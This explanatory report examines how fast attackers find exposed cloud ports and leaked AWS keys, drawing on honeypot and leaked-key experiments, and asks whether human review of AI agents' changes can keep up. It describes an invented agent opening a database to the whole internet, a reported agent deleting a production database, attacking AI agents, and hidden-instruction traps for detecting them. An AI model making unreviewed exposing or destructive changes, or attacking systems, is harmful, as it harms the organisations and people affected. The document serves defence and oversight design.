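# How Fast Exposed Systems Are Attacked, and Whether Human Review of AI Agents' Changes Can Keep Up

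## Background: a change, an attacker and a reviewer

Organisations that run software on the internet keep adding servers, adjusting firewalls, and issuing passwords and keys. Occasionally one of these changes creates an exposure, meaning that outsiders on the internet can reach or use something they should not, such as a private database or a published key. The cause is often a misconfiguration, which is a wrong setting rather than a flaw in the software itself. Attackers look for such mistakes with automated programs that search the whole internet. The organisation relies on a person to review changes before or after they take effect. AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by issuing commands or editing files themselves) now make some of these changes, so it matters whether human review can still happen in time.

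Suppose a company keeps a test database on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage. The database runs on Postgres, a widely used database program that listens on port 5432. A port is a number that directs a connection to one program on a machine. An engineer asks an AI agent to give an outside contractor access. The agent does not know the contractor's network address, so it writes a firewall rule that admits every address on the internet. It keeps the existing password, a weak one that somebody chose when only colleagues could reach the machine. The contractor connects without trouble, and the task looks finished.

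The weak password had done no harm while the port was closed, but it made opening the port much more dangerous. The agent's change is one line about the firewall, so a reviewer who reads it sees nothing about the password.

With invented clock times, the story runs like this:

| Time | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | The agent edits the file that describes the firewall | Nothing has changed on the live system |
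| Tuesday 14:02 | The agent applies the file, and anyone can now reach port 5432 | The exposure opens |
| Tuesday 14:31 | A scanning program gets an answer from the port | Time to discovery: 29 minutes |
| Tuesday 16:12 | A password-guessing program logs in | Time to compromise: 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Wednesday 09:20 | An engineer reads through Tuesday's changes and notices the rule | The port is still open |
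| Wednesday 09:45 | The engineer has removed the rule and set a new password | Review latency and exposure window: both 19 hours 43 minutes |

Time to discovery runs from when the exposure opens to the first outside probe that finds it. Time to compromise runs from the same moment until an outsider first gains access or, if the exposure is a leaked key, first uses the key. Review latency runs from when someone proposes or makes a change until a person has judged it and acted on that judgement. It includes the time taken to act because an exposure can stay open after someone notices it. The engineer understood the problem at 09:20, but the port stayed open for another 25 minutes. The exposure window runs from when the exposure opens until outsiders can no longer use it.

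Review latency and the exposure window coincide here only because the change went live at once and the repair worked. If the change had waited for approval and the reviewer had refused it, the latency might have been just as long, but the exposure window would have been zero. The harm can also last longer than the window. Whoever logged in at 16:12 had seventeen and a half hours to copy the data or create their own account, and closing the port doesn't delete the copy or the account.

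### What an agent can change in a cloud account

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways an engineer or an agent can manage a cloud account: programming libraries, typed commands, infrastructure as code, and clicks in a web console. All four send requests to the provider's API, the interface through which programs create, alter and delete resources. A check on one route therefore does not cover the others. For example, an agent with credentials for typed commands can open port 5432 without changing any file that a colleague would review.

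Infrastructure as code offers the most natural point for reviewing a change. An organisation describes its servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool such as Terraform works out which API requests will make the running system match the files. An edit has no effect on the running system until it is applied, so a person can first read both the edit and Terraform's list of planned changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) names Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Devin among the agents already working on such files.

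The same mechanism can make a repair fail. If the engineer closes the port by hand in the web console on Wednesday but leaves the file as it is, the next person to apply the file may well reopen the port, because the file still declares it open. If the engineer corrects the file but forgets to apply it, the port stays open.

The firewall in the story is what AWS calls a security group, a list of rules about which addresses may reach which ports. According to AWS's *Infrastructure security*, network access to one of its managed databases is off until someone writes a rule to allow it. The agent's rule allows the range 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every address in IPv4, the older and still very common system of internet addresses. Snyk, which sells security checks for code, has a ready-made check for this error and recommends fixing it by putting a narrower range in one attribute.

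Once the agent applies the new rule, it takes effect automatically on every resource in the security group, according to AWS's *Security group rules*. A rule meant for one test database can therefore open the same port on other machines, which the engineer who assigned the task may not have intended. Removing the rule may not disconnect an intruder who is already connected, because the effect of some rule changes depends on how AWS tracks traffic.

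An agent can also expose an account by leaking a key. Programs that manage an AWS account usually prove their identity with credentials, and access keys are a common kind. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* describes an access key as a long-term credential with two parts, an identifier and a secret, which a program uses together to sign its requests. AWS's *Secure access keys* says that anyone who holds both parts has the same access as the owner. Depending on the owner's permissions, that may mean only reading one folder of files, or it may include renting machines at the owner's expense, reading stored data, rewriting firewall rules, and creating more keys.

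Suppose the agent, while helping the contractor, had copied such a key into a configuration file and uploaded the file to a public code repository. The stages are the same. Exposure begins with the upload, discovery happens when an outsider's program finds the key, and compromise happens when an outsider first uses it. But the exposure window ends only when someone revokes the key so that it stops working. Deleting the file is not enough. Dylan Ayrey, who created the secret-searching tool TruffleHog, points out that outsiders can still retrieve data from a deleted GitHub repository as long as one fork, or linked copy, of it exists.

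### Why attackers arrive unasked

Nobody has to choose the company as a target. IPv4 has 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion, and a program can simply try them all. ZMap, a free scanning tool that appeared in 2013, goes through the addresses in a scrambled order and sends each one a small packet that asks to open a connection on a given port. It keeps no list of open requests while it waits, which is a large part of why it is fast. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, put its top rate on an ordinary one-gigabit connection at 1.488 million packets a second. At that rate one machine covers every IPv4 address on one port in

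2^32 / 1,488,000 ≈ 2,886 seconds, or about 48 minutes.

A scanner that repeated this sweep without pause, in the same order each time, would reach a newly opened port after 24 minutes on average. With ten such scanners working independently, the first would arrive after about 4.4 minutes (48/11) on average. Real scanners may run more slowly, pause, or scan other ports, so these figures are no substitute for measured attack times. They do show that a scanner can reach a new port within minutes without special skill or luck.

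A response from a port proves only that something is there. A second program connects to the addresses that responded and works out which service is running. If the service is Postgres and requires a password, an attacker's program can try common user names and passwords from a list. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v4.0.1 L1.audit*, an automated checklist for AWS accounts, lists such guessing among the risks of a database that accepts connections from anywhere. At this stage, the weak password in the story largely determines the gap between time to discovery and time to compromise.

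Many scans are not malicious. Researchers scan to study the internet, and security firms scan to warn their customers. However, ZMap's makers also report that variants of two botnets (networks of hijacked devices), Mirai and Medusa, had ZMap built into their malware. The owner of the database usually cannot tell from a single probe whether the scanner is malicious. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "attacker" only for a scanner that tries to log in, bypass a login or alter the service. The distinction matters when interpreting any measurement of speed, because the probe that ends the time to discovery may come from a university.

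Even a harmless scan can help an attacker, though, if the scanner publishes what it finds. Shodan is a search engine for devices instead of web pages. It contacts machines across the internet and indexes their banners, the short descriptions that a service sends to anyone who connects. Its competitor Censys scans continuously, and probes known cloud networks at least once a day on 300 ports associated with cloud infrastructure, according to *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025). Someone looking for open databases can search an index like this instead of scanning. The Censys team acknowledges that attackers have used both services to find vulnerable systems, and says it now tailors access to what each user needs.

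Attackers can find leaked keys without scanning. GitHub, the most widely used site for storing and sharing code, publishes a feed of activity in public repositories. When a developer uploads a commit (a saved set of changes), the feed lists the repository's name and the commit's identifier. A program can read the feed, fetch each new commit and search its text for keys. AWS keys are easy to search for because the identifiers of long-term keys begin with the letters AKIA (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019, *How Bad Can It Git?*). The secret half of the key has no such label, but developers tend to leave it close to the identifier, so finding one usually leads to the other. The attacker can then try the pair on AWS and see immediately whether it works.

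Ayrey told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that his company watches this feed to warn the owners of leaked keys, and that it has evidence that attackers watch it too. It is somewhat unclear how quickly events appear in the feed. GitHub deliberately delayed it by five minutes in 2018 (*Public events API delayed by five minutes*, 2018). GitHub (2025) later said that events had taken up to eight hours to appear and would in future appear almost immediately, while GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events* gives a delay of 30 seconds to six hours. Leaked keys can also be found without the feed. Meli and his co-authors used GitHub's search function, which returned newly uploaded files in near real time.

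### Where the reviewer stands

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to keep a person involved in an agent's work: pre-execution approval, post-execution review and escalation triggers. Operators choose among these in the software around the model, and can vary the choice by task or tool. A company might require approval for deletions, review firewall edits the next morning, and let the agent restart test servers on its own.

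When a reviewer must approve the agent's firewall rule before it takes effect, the attacker's speed hardly matters. The port stays closed whether the review takes five minutes or three days, so the delay holds up the contractor but doesn't help a faster attacker. The outcome depends on whether the reviewer spots the mistake. If the reviewer misses it, the approved rule opens the port, and perhaps nobody is due to check it again. The port could then stay open for weeks, which is enough time for even a slow attacker.

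When review happens after the change, the reviewer must still notice the mistake, but must also finish repairing it before an outsider gets in. Even an excellent reviewer who starts on Wednesday morning is too late if a simple password-guessing program got in on Tuesday afternoon. If A is the time to compromise and R is the review latency, the company avoids compromise only when R is smaller than A.

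An exposure does damage only when somebody uses it, which gives a reviewer some time to catch it first. A deletion does its damage immediately and needs no attacker. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage. No reviewer checking the agent's work afterwards could have acted quickly enough to prevent the deletion.

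"Execution" can mean that the agent has finished its task or that its change has taken effect. Whether a review comes before or after the change depends on whether outsiders can already reach the port when the person looks. An agent that edits a Terraform file and submits the edit for a colleague's approval has finished its task, but the port is still closed, so the review comes before the change. If the company's system applies each edit automatically and a colleague reads it later, the review comes after the change, even though the colleague may be looking at the same page.

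Under escalation, the agent works alone until a warning sign appears. Zhou and co-authors give as examples actions that touch sensitive data, irreversible operations, and low confidence. The Postgres change could trigger none of these, because it concerns a test database, one edit reverses it, and the agent has little reason for doubt after watching the contractor connect. A trigger for any rule with the range 0.0.0.0/0 would stop the change before it went live, and the attacker's speed would again hardly matter. If the alarm sounds only once the port is open, the reviewer must close the port before an attacker gets in, as with review after the change. R would probably be shorter, though, since nobody has to wait for the morning's reading. If no trigger fires, no review starts, and the port stays open until somebody happens to notice it, which gives even a slow attacker time to get in.

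## Honeypot experiments with exposed services

Researchers measure the time to compromise with honeypots, decoy systems put online to record who attacks them, how, and when. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so every connection to it is at least a little suspicious. Researchers also know exactly when the exposure began, which the owner of a misconfigured system often does not.

The published times run from under a minute to four months. Much of that range comes from researchers timing different events. A scan means only that a program contacted the decoy, and a login attempt means that somebody tried a password. A compromise means that the password worked, or that somebody used what the decoy contained. Only the time to compromise gives A, the time that a reviewer working after the change has to beat, and most of the well-known figures measure an earlier event.

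### Unit 42's 320 decoys

*Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds* comes closest to measuring A. For this study, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran 320 honeypots in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in July and August 2021, divided evenly among four services. SSH gives an administrator a command line on a remote machine, RDP shows the screen of a remote Windows machine, Samba shares files over a network, and Postgres is the database from the story above.

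The researchers deliberately gave a few accounts on the decoys weak usernames and passwords, such as "admin" and "admin" or "guest" and "guest". They timed each decoy until an outsider logged in with one of these pairs. A controller program then reset the decoy and put it back online, so the researchers also recorded how often attackers came back.

| Service | Mean time to first compromise | In hours |
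|---|---|---|
| SSH | 184 minutes | 3 h 4 min |
| Postgres | 511 minutes | 8 h 31 min |
| RDP | 667 minutes | 11 h 7 min |
| Samba | 2,485 minutes | 41 h 25 min |

Attackers compromised 80% of the decoys within 24 hours and all of them within a week. Samba decoys lasted longest by a wide margin, with a mean time to compromise of well over a day. Unit 42 does not say which services the 64 decoys that survived the first day were running, but many of them were probably running Samba.

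These numbers apply fairly well to the invented story, because its database also had a weak password. The port opened at 14:02 on Tuesday. A break-in after the mean time for Postgres would have happened at 22:33 that evening, about eleven hours before the engineer finished the repair.

A single attacker compromised 96% of the study's 80 Postgres decoys, or about 77 of them, within 30 seconds. This must be the time the attacker took to work through decoys that were already running, not how long the decoys lasted after going online. If 77 decoys had lasted only 30 seconds, the other three would have had to last about nine and a half days each for the mean to reach 511 minutes, and none lasted more than a week. A company with several exposures of the same kind may lose all of them in one such sweep.

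The SSH figures are also puzzling. Attackers compromised each SSH decoy 26 times a day on average, or once every 55 minutes, yet the first compromise took 184 minutes. Perhaps attackers take a short while to add a new machine to their lists. A few heavily attacked machines could also have raised the daily average (the most compromises of any one decoy in a day was 169), while typical machines had fewer attackers and a longer time to first compromise.

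On 48 of the decoys, Unit 42 also blocked the addresses of known scanners, using a list of 600 to 3,000 addresses that it updated daily. The protected decoys saw about as many attackers as the unprotected ones, seemingly because attackers change addresses too quickly for such lists. Unit 42 saw 85% of the attacking addresses on only one day each, and just 18% reached more than one decoy. It compared the number of attackers but not how soon they arrived, so blocking may still delay the first break-in a little. But an organisation can't count on a blocklist to give its reviewer more time.

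### Scans, login attempts and compromises

In *Exposed*, a 2019 paper for the security company Sophos, Boddy measured the time to an earlier event, the first login attempt. Boddy put SSH decoys in ten AWS data centres around the world and recorded them for 30 days. Most of the work used decoys that rejected every password. The decoy in São Paulo received its first login attempt after 52 seconds, and the one in Ireland after an hour and 45 minutes. The median of the ten was about 34 minutes.

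The 52-second time was probably due largely to luck. Over the month, the São Paulo decoy ranked eighth of the ten in login attempts, and the Irish decoy, which had taken the longest to receive its first, ranked third.

Boddy's totals also allow a rough estimate of how long a weak password survives once the guessing begins. The ten decoys together received 5,447,956 login attempts in 720 hours, and 15,735 of these tried the password "123456". On each decoy that makes

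15,735 / (10 × 720) ≈ 2.2 tries an hour, or one about every 27 minutes.

Attackers tried the password "raspberry", the factory setting on a popular small computer, only about once every four hours. The real wait would be longer in both cases, because attackers must also guess the right user name and their attempts tend to come in bursts. But the estimate makes Unit 42's three hours for SSH look reasonable, and it suggests that the time between the first attempt and a compromise depends heavily on how common the password is.

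Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) measured both how long it took for someone to reach a decoy and how long it took for someone to use the AWS access key planted in it. Orca, which sells cloud security software, set out nine kinds of decoy between January and May 2023. Each contained a canary key, a decoy credential that raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it.

A web server had its first visitor after 3 minutes, an SSH server after 4 minutes, Elasticsearch (a program for searching large collections of data) after 2 hours, and Redis (a fast data store) after 2.5 hours. Nobody used the keys on any of these four.

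The four services were not necessarily safe. The SSH decoy accepted any user name and password, and attackers made hundreds of attempts to install malware or cryptominers (programs that use other people's machines to earn cryptocurrency). They apparently wanted computing power rather than the key, although it was in the folder where AWS credentials are normally kept. On Redis, visitors made 384 attempts to load a module that Orca Security associates with a cryptomining campaign. For these services, measuring the time until someone uses the key can therefore miss a compromise, while measuring the time until first access may count a harmless visitor. Any compromise happened after the first access, but the published times don't show how long after.

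Orca measured its headline time of one hour for storage buckets from when it advertised their names online. A bucket is a folder in S3, AWS's file storage service, and an outsider has to know or guess its name to open it. Orca first made 13 public buckets with names it knew attackers tried. Visitors found only one of them by guessing, within two days, and Orca suspects that this visitor may have been harmless. The company then posted the names of nine buckets on sites such as Pastebin, Twitter and Reddit. Within three hours visitors had opened six buckets, and someone first used a key 8 hours after access.

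In TechTarget's *Attackers discovering exposed cloud assets within minutes* (2023), Orca researcher Tohar Braun defended the advertising. He argued that a company with a website inevitably exposes bucket names, for instance in the code of its web pages, and that attackers collect them with automated tools. This is plausible for a bucket that serves a public website. But the twelve buckets that nobody guessed are probably a better guide to a test bucket that an agent has just created and no page links to.

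The remaining decoys were harder still to find. Orca put container images (packaged programs ready to run) in a public AWS registry, and for two months nobody downloaded them. The company then posted a question on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, that included the details needed to fetch one of the images. Four months passed before two outsiders downloaded the images and used the keys. Nobody accessed a similar image on Docker Hub or a public copy of a machine's disk. The speed of discovery therefore seems to depend on how easily a program can list the targets. A scanner can check every IPv4 address for an open port in less than an hour, but has no comparable way to list every bucket.

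Wiz, another cloud security company, has measured how soon attackers target Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Wiz (2023) measured the time to the first malicious scan, which was 22 minutes on EKS (Amazon's version of the service), 2 hours 13 minutes on AKS (Microsoft's), and just under three hours on GKE (Google's). Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025) instead measured the time to the first "attack attempt", which was 18 minutes on AKS and 28 minutes on EKS.

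These figures are weak evidence of a trend. The time for AKS clusters fell to a seventh of the earlier figure, but the time for EKS rose, and a scan and an attack attempt may be different events. Wiz's summaries also give neither the number of clusters nor a rule for recognising a malicious scan. If each time comes from only a few clusters, variation like that among Boddy's ten decoys could easily produce both changes. The times don't show that anyone broke into a cluster in either year.

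| Study | Decoy | What stops the clock | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boddy, 2019 | SSH | A login attempt | 52 seconds to 1 h 45 min |
| Unit 42, 2021 | SSH, Postgres, RDP, Samba | A successful login | Means of 184, 511, 667 and 2,485 minutes |
| Orca Security, 2023 | Web server, SSH, Elasticsearch, Redis | First access, harmful or not | 3 min, 4 min, 2 h, 2.5 h |
| Orca Security, 2023 | Key in an advertised bucket | Use of the key | 8 hours |
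| Wiz, 2023 | EKS, AKS, GKE clusters | A malicious scan | 22 min, 2 h 13 min, under 3 h |
| Wiz, 2025 | AKS, EKS clusters | An attack attempt | 18 min, 28 min |

For SSH, the times get longer as the event gets more serious: 4 minutes to a first access, a median of 34 minutes to a login attempt, and a mean of 184 minutes to a successful login. The figures come from different years and decoys, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. Even so, a manager who plans around 184 minutes may think review after the change has a chance, while planning around 4 minutes will make it seem hopeless.

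### What skews the times

Two identical honeypots, timed the same way, can still give very different results. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich and colleagues investigated why, using honeypots at five cloud providers and two American educational networks.

One cause is the address's history. Cloud providers recycle addresses, so a new server may inherit one that the search engine Shodan or Censys has already listed. To isolate this effect, the researchers used addresses at Stanford whose history they knew. Eight had hosted nothing for at least four years, and the researchers kept the search engines away from them. Another seven had hosted a web page for at least two years, and both engines had listed them. Another 18 were clean at the start, and the researchers let one search engine find one service on each.

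Web servers on the previously listed addresses received 7.3 times as much malicious traffic per hour as those on the clean addresses. This result is the source of the often-quoted claim that a listed address attracts seven times more exploits. The effect was smaller for SSH, where a current or past listing multiplied malicious traffic by 1.7 to 2.8. Attackers also tried about three times as many different SSH passwords on listed services, which matters a good deal for weak passwords that are not among the most common.

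An engineer who opens a port on a cloud machine rarely knows the history of its address, and a company that runs decoys in the cloud usually doesn't either. A decoy may be attacked sooner if attackers already had its address on their lists than if nobody had noticed it before.

Location also affects attacks, though perhaps not always their number. Unit 42 counted 50% more attacks on its SSH decoys in the Asia-Pacific region than on those in North America, and 263% more than on those in Europe. Izhikevich and colleagues found no significant difference between continents in the median volume of scanning. Asia-Pacific stood out in their study too, but mainly in who attacked and which user names and passwords the attackers tried.

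Both results could be right. A few machines with extreme traffic can raise a region's average without changing its median, and *Cloud Watching* reports such machines. One of four identical decoys in a Singapore data centre drew about a thousand times as many scanning addresses from a particular network as the others did. The researchers therefore advise against comparing regions with only one decoy in each, the setup Boddy used across ten data centres.

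Harmless scanners are a third source of error, because a study that measures the time to first contact can count one as an attack. In the *Cloud Watching* data, 24% of the traffic to SSH never tried to get past the login, and 75% of the messages sent to web servers on the usual port contained no exploit. Harmless scanners are also hard to filter out. GreyNoise, a company that identifies scanners, could not classify 78% of the scanning addresses it saw in 2022. This has little effect on Unit 42's times, because the operator of a harmless scanner has no reason to log in with a guessed password.

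### Decoys of AI software

Most of the experiments so far used services that are decades old. AI software has recently given attackers new targets, such as model servers and tools for other agents, and an agent that sets one up may expose it instead of a database.

*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy run for Pillar Security, an AI security company. The decoy imitated the gateway of Clawdbot, an AI agent that people install on their own machines to manage their messages and accounts. Until late January 2026, the real gateway required no password by default. The first probes arrived within minutes and the first attempts to exploit the gateway within hours. Many requests used commands from Clawdbot's source code, so the attackers, or whoever wrote their tools, had studied the code. But the attempts to run programs on the machine called a function that the gateway does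 not have, so the experiment timed scans and attack attempts rather than successful attacks. All the traffic came from seven addresses, one of which sent 67% of it, so these times reflect the behavior of few attackers.

Counts of attacks on AI servers are similarly lopsided. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions against its decoy servers for Ollama, a program for running language models locally, between October 2025 and January 2026. A single campaign over the New Year produced 80,469 (88%) of these sessions. According to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026), analysts judged that the attackers were mainly gathering information for later attacks.

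*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports a longer and more recent experiment. Four Ollama decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, ran for 84 days up to 20 September 2026 and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these requests, 79% were only for the server's version or its list of models. The rest included attempts to read files with AWS credentials, install a cryptominer, and plant altered models under the names of genuine ones.

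Ollama has no login by default, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use it, and the distinction between a scan and a compromise largely disappears. In Elzer and colleagues' data, 1,013 addresses, more than a third of the total, sent a prompt to the decoy's main text-generation function. Most prompts were trivial sums, such as seven times eight, probably to test whether a real model was answering. On a real server, each prompt would have used the owner's hardware, and the time to compromise, as defined here, would have run only until the first one. An engineer who exposes such a server by mistake doesn't get the extra hours that a password, even a weak one, seems to have given Unit 42's decoys.

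Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* documents attackers who ran their own code on decoys. Several of the attacks involved LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models and stores the keys for all of them. LiteLLM's function for testing a connection to an outside tool ran whatever command the tester supplied. Attackers supplied a script that downloaded and started a cryptominer, then sent back the reply a working tool would send, so the test seemed to succeed. Other attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, because it was not in any file.

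These are clearly compromises, but Wiz gives no times or counts for them. Many relied on software flaws, which a reviewer could not have found by reading a firewall rule. A few needed only a wrong setting. For example, some attackers used LiteLLM's default master key, which the decoy's operators had left in place as a careless owner might. Wiz advises owners to treat any AI server that is open to the internet without a login as already compromised. The advice is cautious, but the Ollama data suggest it is close to accurate.

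Two other companies report real misuse. Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, and one attacker stole credentials from it and tried to misuse its agent. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI decoys. It also describes attackers who took over other people's exposed models to run their own attack agents, so the owner of an open model server may pay for someone else's attacks.

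### How many attackers are AI agents

The attackers in most of these experiments were probably fixed scripts, which try the same steps on every target. An AI agent can choose its next step based on what it finds. If agents are replacing scripts, the attack times measured in 2019 or 2021 may overstate how long a reviewer has.

The best measurement of AI agents' share of attacks is still an old one from Palisade Research, an AI risk research group. It ran SSH decoys with weak passwords, made them visible to Shodan and Censys, and hid instructions in the decoys' responses that an AI agent might follow but a script would ignore. To separate agents from people, the researchers also timed the replies, since agents in their tests often answered in under about 1.5 seconds. In three months the decoys logged 7,584,034 interactions. Seven possible agents followed the hidden instructions, and an eighth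 both followed them and passed the timing test. Together, the eight represent about one in a million interactions, or 0.0001%.

The figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the share of attackers that are agents. It is a handful of agents divided by all interactions, and a simple password-guessing program produces a huge number of interactions. At the rate Boddy recorded, one decoy receives more than half a million login attempts in a month. The total also includes every login attempt, although only visitors who got into the decoy could encounter the traps.

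The trap itself has also become less effective. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions are generally unreliable against the strongest current models, and that they reveal the decoy to the agent. The finding is fairly credible because Reworr helped build Palisade's original traps. The paper proposes decoys that hand over something valuable only after the agent has named the model it runs on and written some text, such as a reason for requesting a password. The researchers accept the name if it looks genuine, and otherwise identify the model from its writing style. In tests with 15 models, the two methods together identified the right one about 90% of the time. But the researchers launched those agents themselves, so the result doesn't show what share of attacks on the open internet come from AI agents.

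Careful attack agents may avoid honeypots altogether. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that recognised common honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. If attackers adopt such lists, honeypots will mostly record careless attackers.

Individual cases show that agents now attack exposed systems. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an AI-orchestrated campaign in August 2026 against PaperCut, a program that manages printers. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on research that AWS published on 3 December 2026, describes a case in more detail. AWS had set up a decoy server offering tools for AI agents, including one that seemed to hand out cloud credentials. An attacking agent chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had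 tested the credentials and opened an SSH connection. It took 94 actions over 12.7 minutes, including setting up scheduled jobs to keep its access and listing the account's users and storage buckets.

The 12.7 minutes are counted from when the agent was already talking to the decoy, so they don't measure time to compromise. Scripts already find open ports and guess passwords quickly, and replacing them with agents may not make that part much faster. Agents probably make a bigger difference after the break-in. In the invented story, the intruder logged in at 16:12 on Tuesday. An agent working at this pace would have mapped the account and set up a way back in before 16:30, so a reviewer who closed the port at 17:00 would have stopped very little of this.

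### What decoys cannot show

Decoys are easy targets by design. Unit 42 chose passwords that attackers were bound to try, and Orca's SSH server accepted every password. Their attack times therefore apply to exposures that an outsider can use immediately, and they don't measure how many real exposures are of that kind. If the database in the story had been protected by a long random password, its port might have stayed open for months, scanned daily, without anyone getting in. A company that applies the decoy times to every open port will overestimate its losses.

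In other ways, a decoy may be less attractive than a real database. Orca's Elasticsearch server held a single entry, and Orca suspects that visitors lost interest because there was so little data. A real company's database has a name, links from other systems and records worth stealing. An attacker targeting that company may find the database through those links and work harder on it than a mass scanner would. Decoys record very few such attacks because nobody has a reason to target them specifically.

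Commercial interest also affects which numbers become well known. All the times to a first attack in the comparison above come from companies that sell protection. Orca Security (2023) put "as Little as Two Minutes" in its press release headline. That was the time for keys leaked on GitHub, its fastest result. In its other tests, attackers took up to four months or never acted. Sophos's 52 seconds came from the quickest of ten decoys. Wiz led its 2023 summary with 22 minutes for a new cluster and gave the times for the two slower services further down. Unit 42 wrote that attackers compromised its decoys in minutes, although the fastest of its four means was three hours. None of these figures is false, but each is close to the minimum of what the company measured, and a minimum falls as a company adds decoys, even if attackers get no faster.

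Unit 42's mean times to first compromise can't be converted into chances of compromise without an assumption about how the individual times are spread around them. Unit 42 suggests that the mean resembles the time administrators have to respond, which for Postgres would be 511 minutes, or about eight and a half hours. But if half of the decoys had been compromised after one minute and the other half after 1,021 minutes, the mean would still be 511 minutes, and a reviewer who always took eight hours would protect only half of the databases. If every decoy had lasted exactly 511 minutes, the same reviewer would protect them all.

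## Experiments with deliberately leaked keys

A leaked key takes less work to exploit than an open port because there is no password to guess. Anyone who finds both the ID and the secret of an AWS key can use it immediately. Attacks are also easier to time with leaked keys than with servers. Researchers can disagree about whether a visitor broke into a decoy server, but anyone using an AWS key has to send a request to AWS, which can record the time, the source address and the action requested.

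A researcher creates a key, publishes it where a careless developer or agent might, and waits for the first request signed with it. Many researchers use canary keys from Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst that emails the owner whenever somebody tries one. Such keys are usually meant to catch intruders, and Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, suggest leaving them on employees' computers in places where a thief would look.

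A canary key grants no access, so it shows when someone first uses it but not what a thief would have done next. To find that out, some researchers leak a key that works on a decoy AWS account.

The first request is often GetCallerIdentity, which looks up who a key belongs to. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, the reply gives the account number and identifies the user or role behind the key. The request needs no permissions, and an administrator can't block it by denying permission, because AWS's refusal would contain the same information. A stranger can therefore test any key without knowing what it gives access to or changing anything in the account.

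Thieves send this request to find out which of their keys work, but researchers and security firms send it too. The secret-searching tool TruffleHog uses the keys it finds to check whether they are active. Thinkst Canary's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that the company marks alerts that look like a TruffleHog scan because they resemble attacks but probably aren't full-blown ones. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) describes posting a canary key on GitHub. Alerts began within minutes, and there were so many that the only remedy was to turn them off. One company triggered almost all of them.

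The choice of tool doesn't prove good intentions, however. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an intruder who stole some of the company's secrets and ran TruffleHog to see which ones worked, which triggered an alert because one was a canary key.

The experiments measure time to compromise up to the first use of a leaked key, whatever the motive. The first harmful use may come later or not at all, so the published times are best read as the minimum time an owner might have.

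### Codatus and the 75 repositories

The most careful of the recent experiments imitated the mistake of making a private repository public. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put an AWS key in each of 75 GitHub repositories. It made each repository public for a set period and then made it private again. There were five periods, ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories in each.

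The earliest use of a key came 6 minutes after its repository became public, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. No outsider reached any of the 15 repositories that were public for 60 seconds. The experimenter, who posts as peternovakdev, had expected a minute to be long enough for someone to find the key.

Fifteen escapes are encouraging but don't prove that a one-minute leak is safe. If outsiders caught 18% of such leaks, all fifteen would still escape about one time in twenty (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). At least for this kind of mistake, the result is more convincing because nobody used a key from the other 60 repositories before minute 6.

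Making a repository private again helped much less once someone had read it. Of the 139 uses by outsiders, 38 came after the repository was private again, because the outsiders had already copied the keys. One group kept testing its copies for a day. A reviewer who only reversed the change would therefore not have ended the exposure window.

Three visitors account for all 139 uses:

| Visitor | Uses | Repositories | What it did |
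|---|---|---|---|
| An operation on two rented machines | 126 | 32 | Only GetCallerIdentity, repeatedly |
| A machine running TruffleHog | 8 | 8 | GetCallerIdentity, once per key |
| A machine running a Python script | 5 | 2 | Listed the account's virtual machines and database tables |

Only the third visitor explored the account. GitGuardian and leakscanner, two services that warn owners about leaked keys, also found some of the keys and emailed Codatus, but Codatus couldn't link either service to any use of the keys.

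Outsiders used at most 42 of the 75 keys (32 + 8 + 2), and fewer if any visitors used the same key. At least 33 keys therefore went unused, including at least 18 in repositories that had been public for longer than a minute. Some of these repositories may have gone private again before anyone looked. Still, it seems that a key leaked on GitHub won't necessarily be used, though if it is, it will usually be used quickly.

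The table also shows how much the result depends on a single operation. If that operation's two machines had been offline that week, Codatus would have recorded 13 uses, in no more than ten repositories, and the typical first visit might have come much later. The minute 8 figure probably reflects how quickly one collector of keys works.

A delay in GitHub's activity feed may explain that pace. GitHub introduced a five-minute delay in 2018, and fetching the repository and trying the key would take another minute or more, which together roughly match the times of first use that Codatus saw. On the forum where the experiment appeared, peternovakdev agreed that something must delay when repositories appear in the feed. The explanation is not certain, since GitHub's current documentation allows for much shorter and much longer delays.

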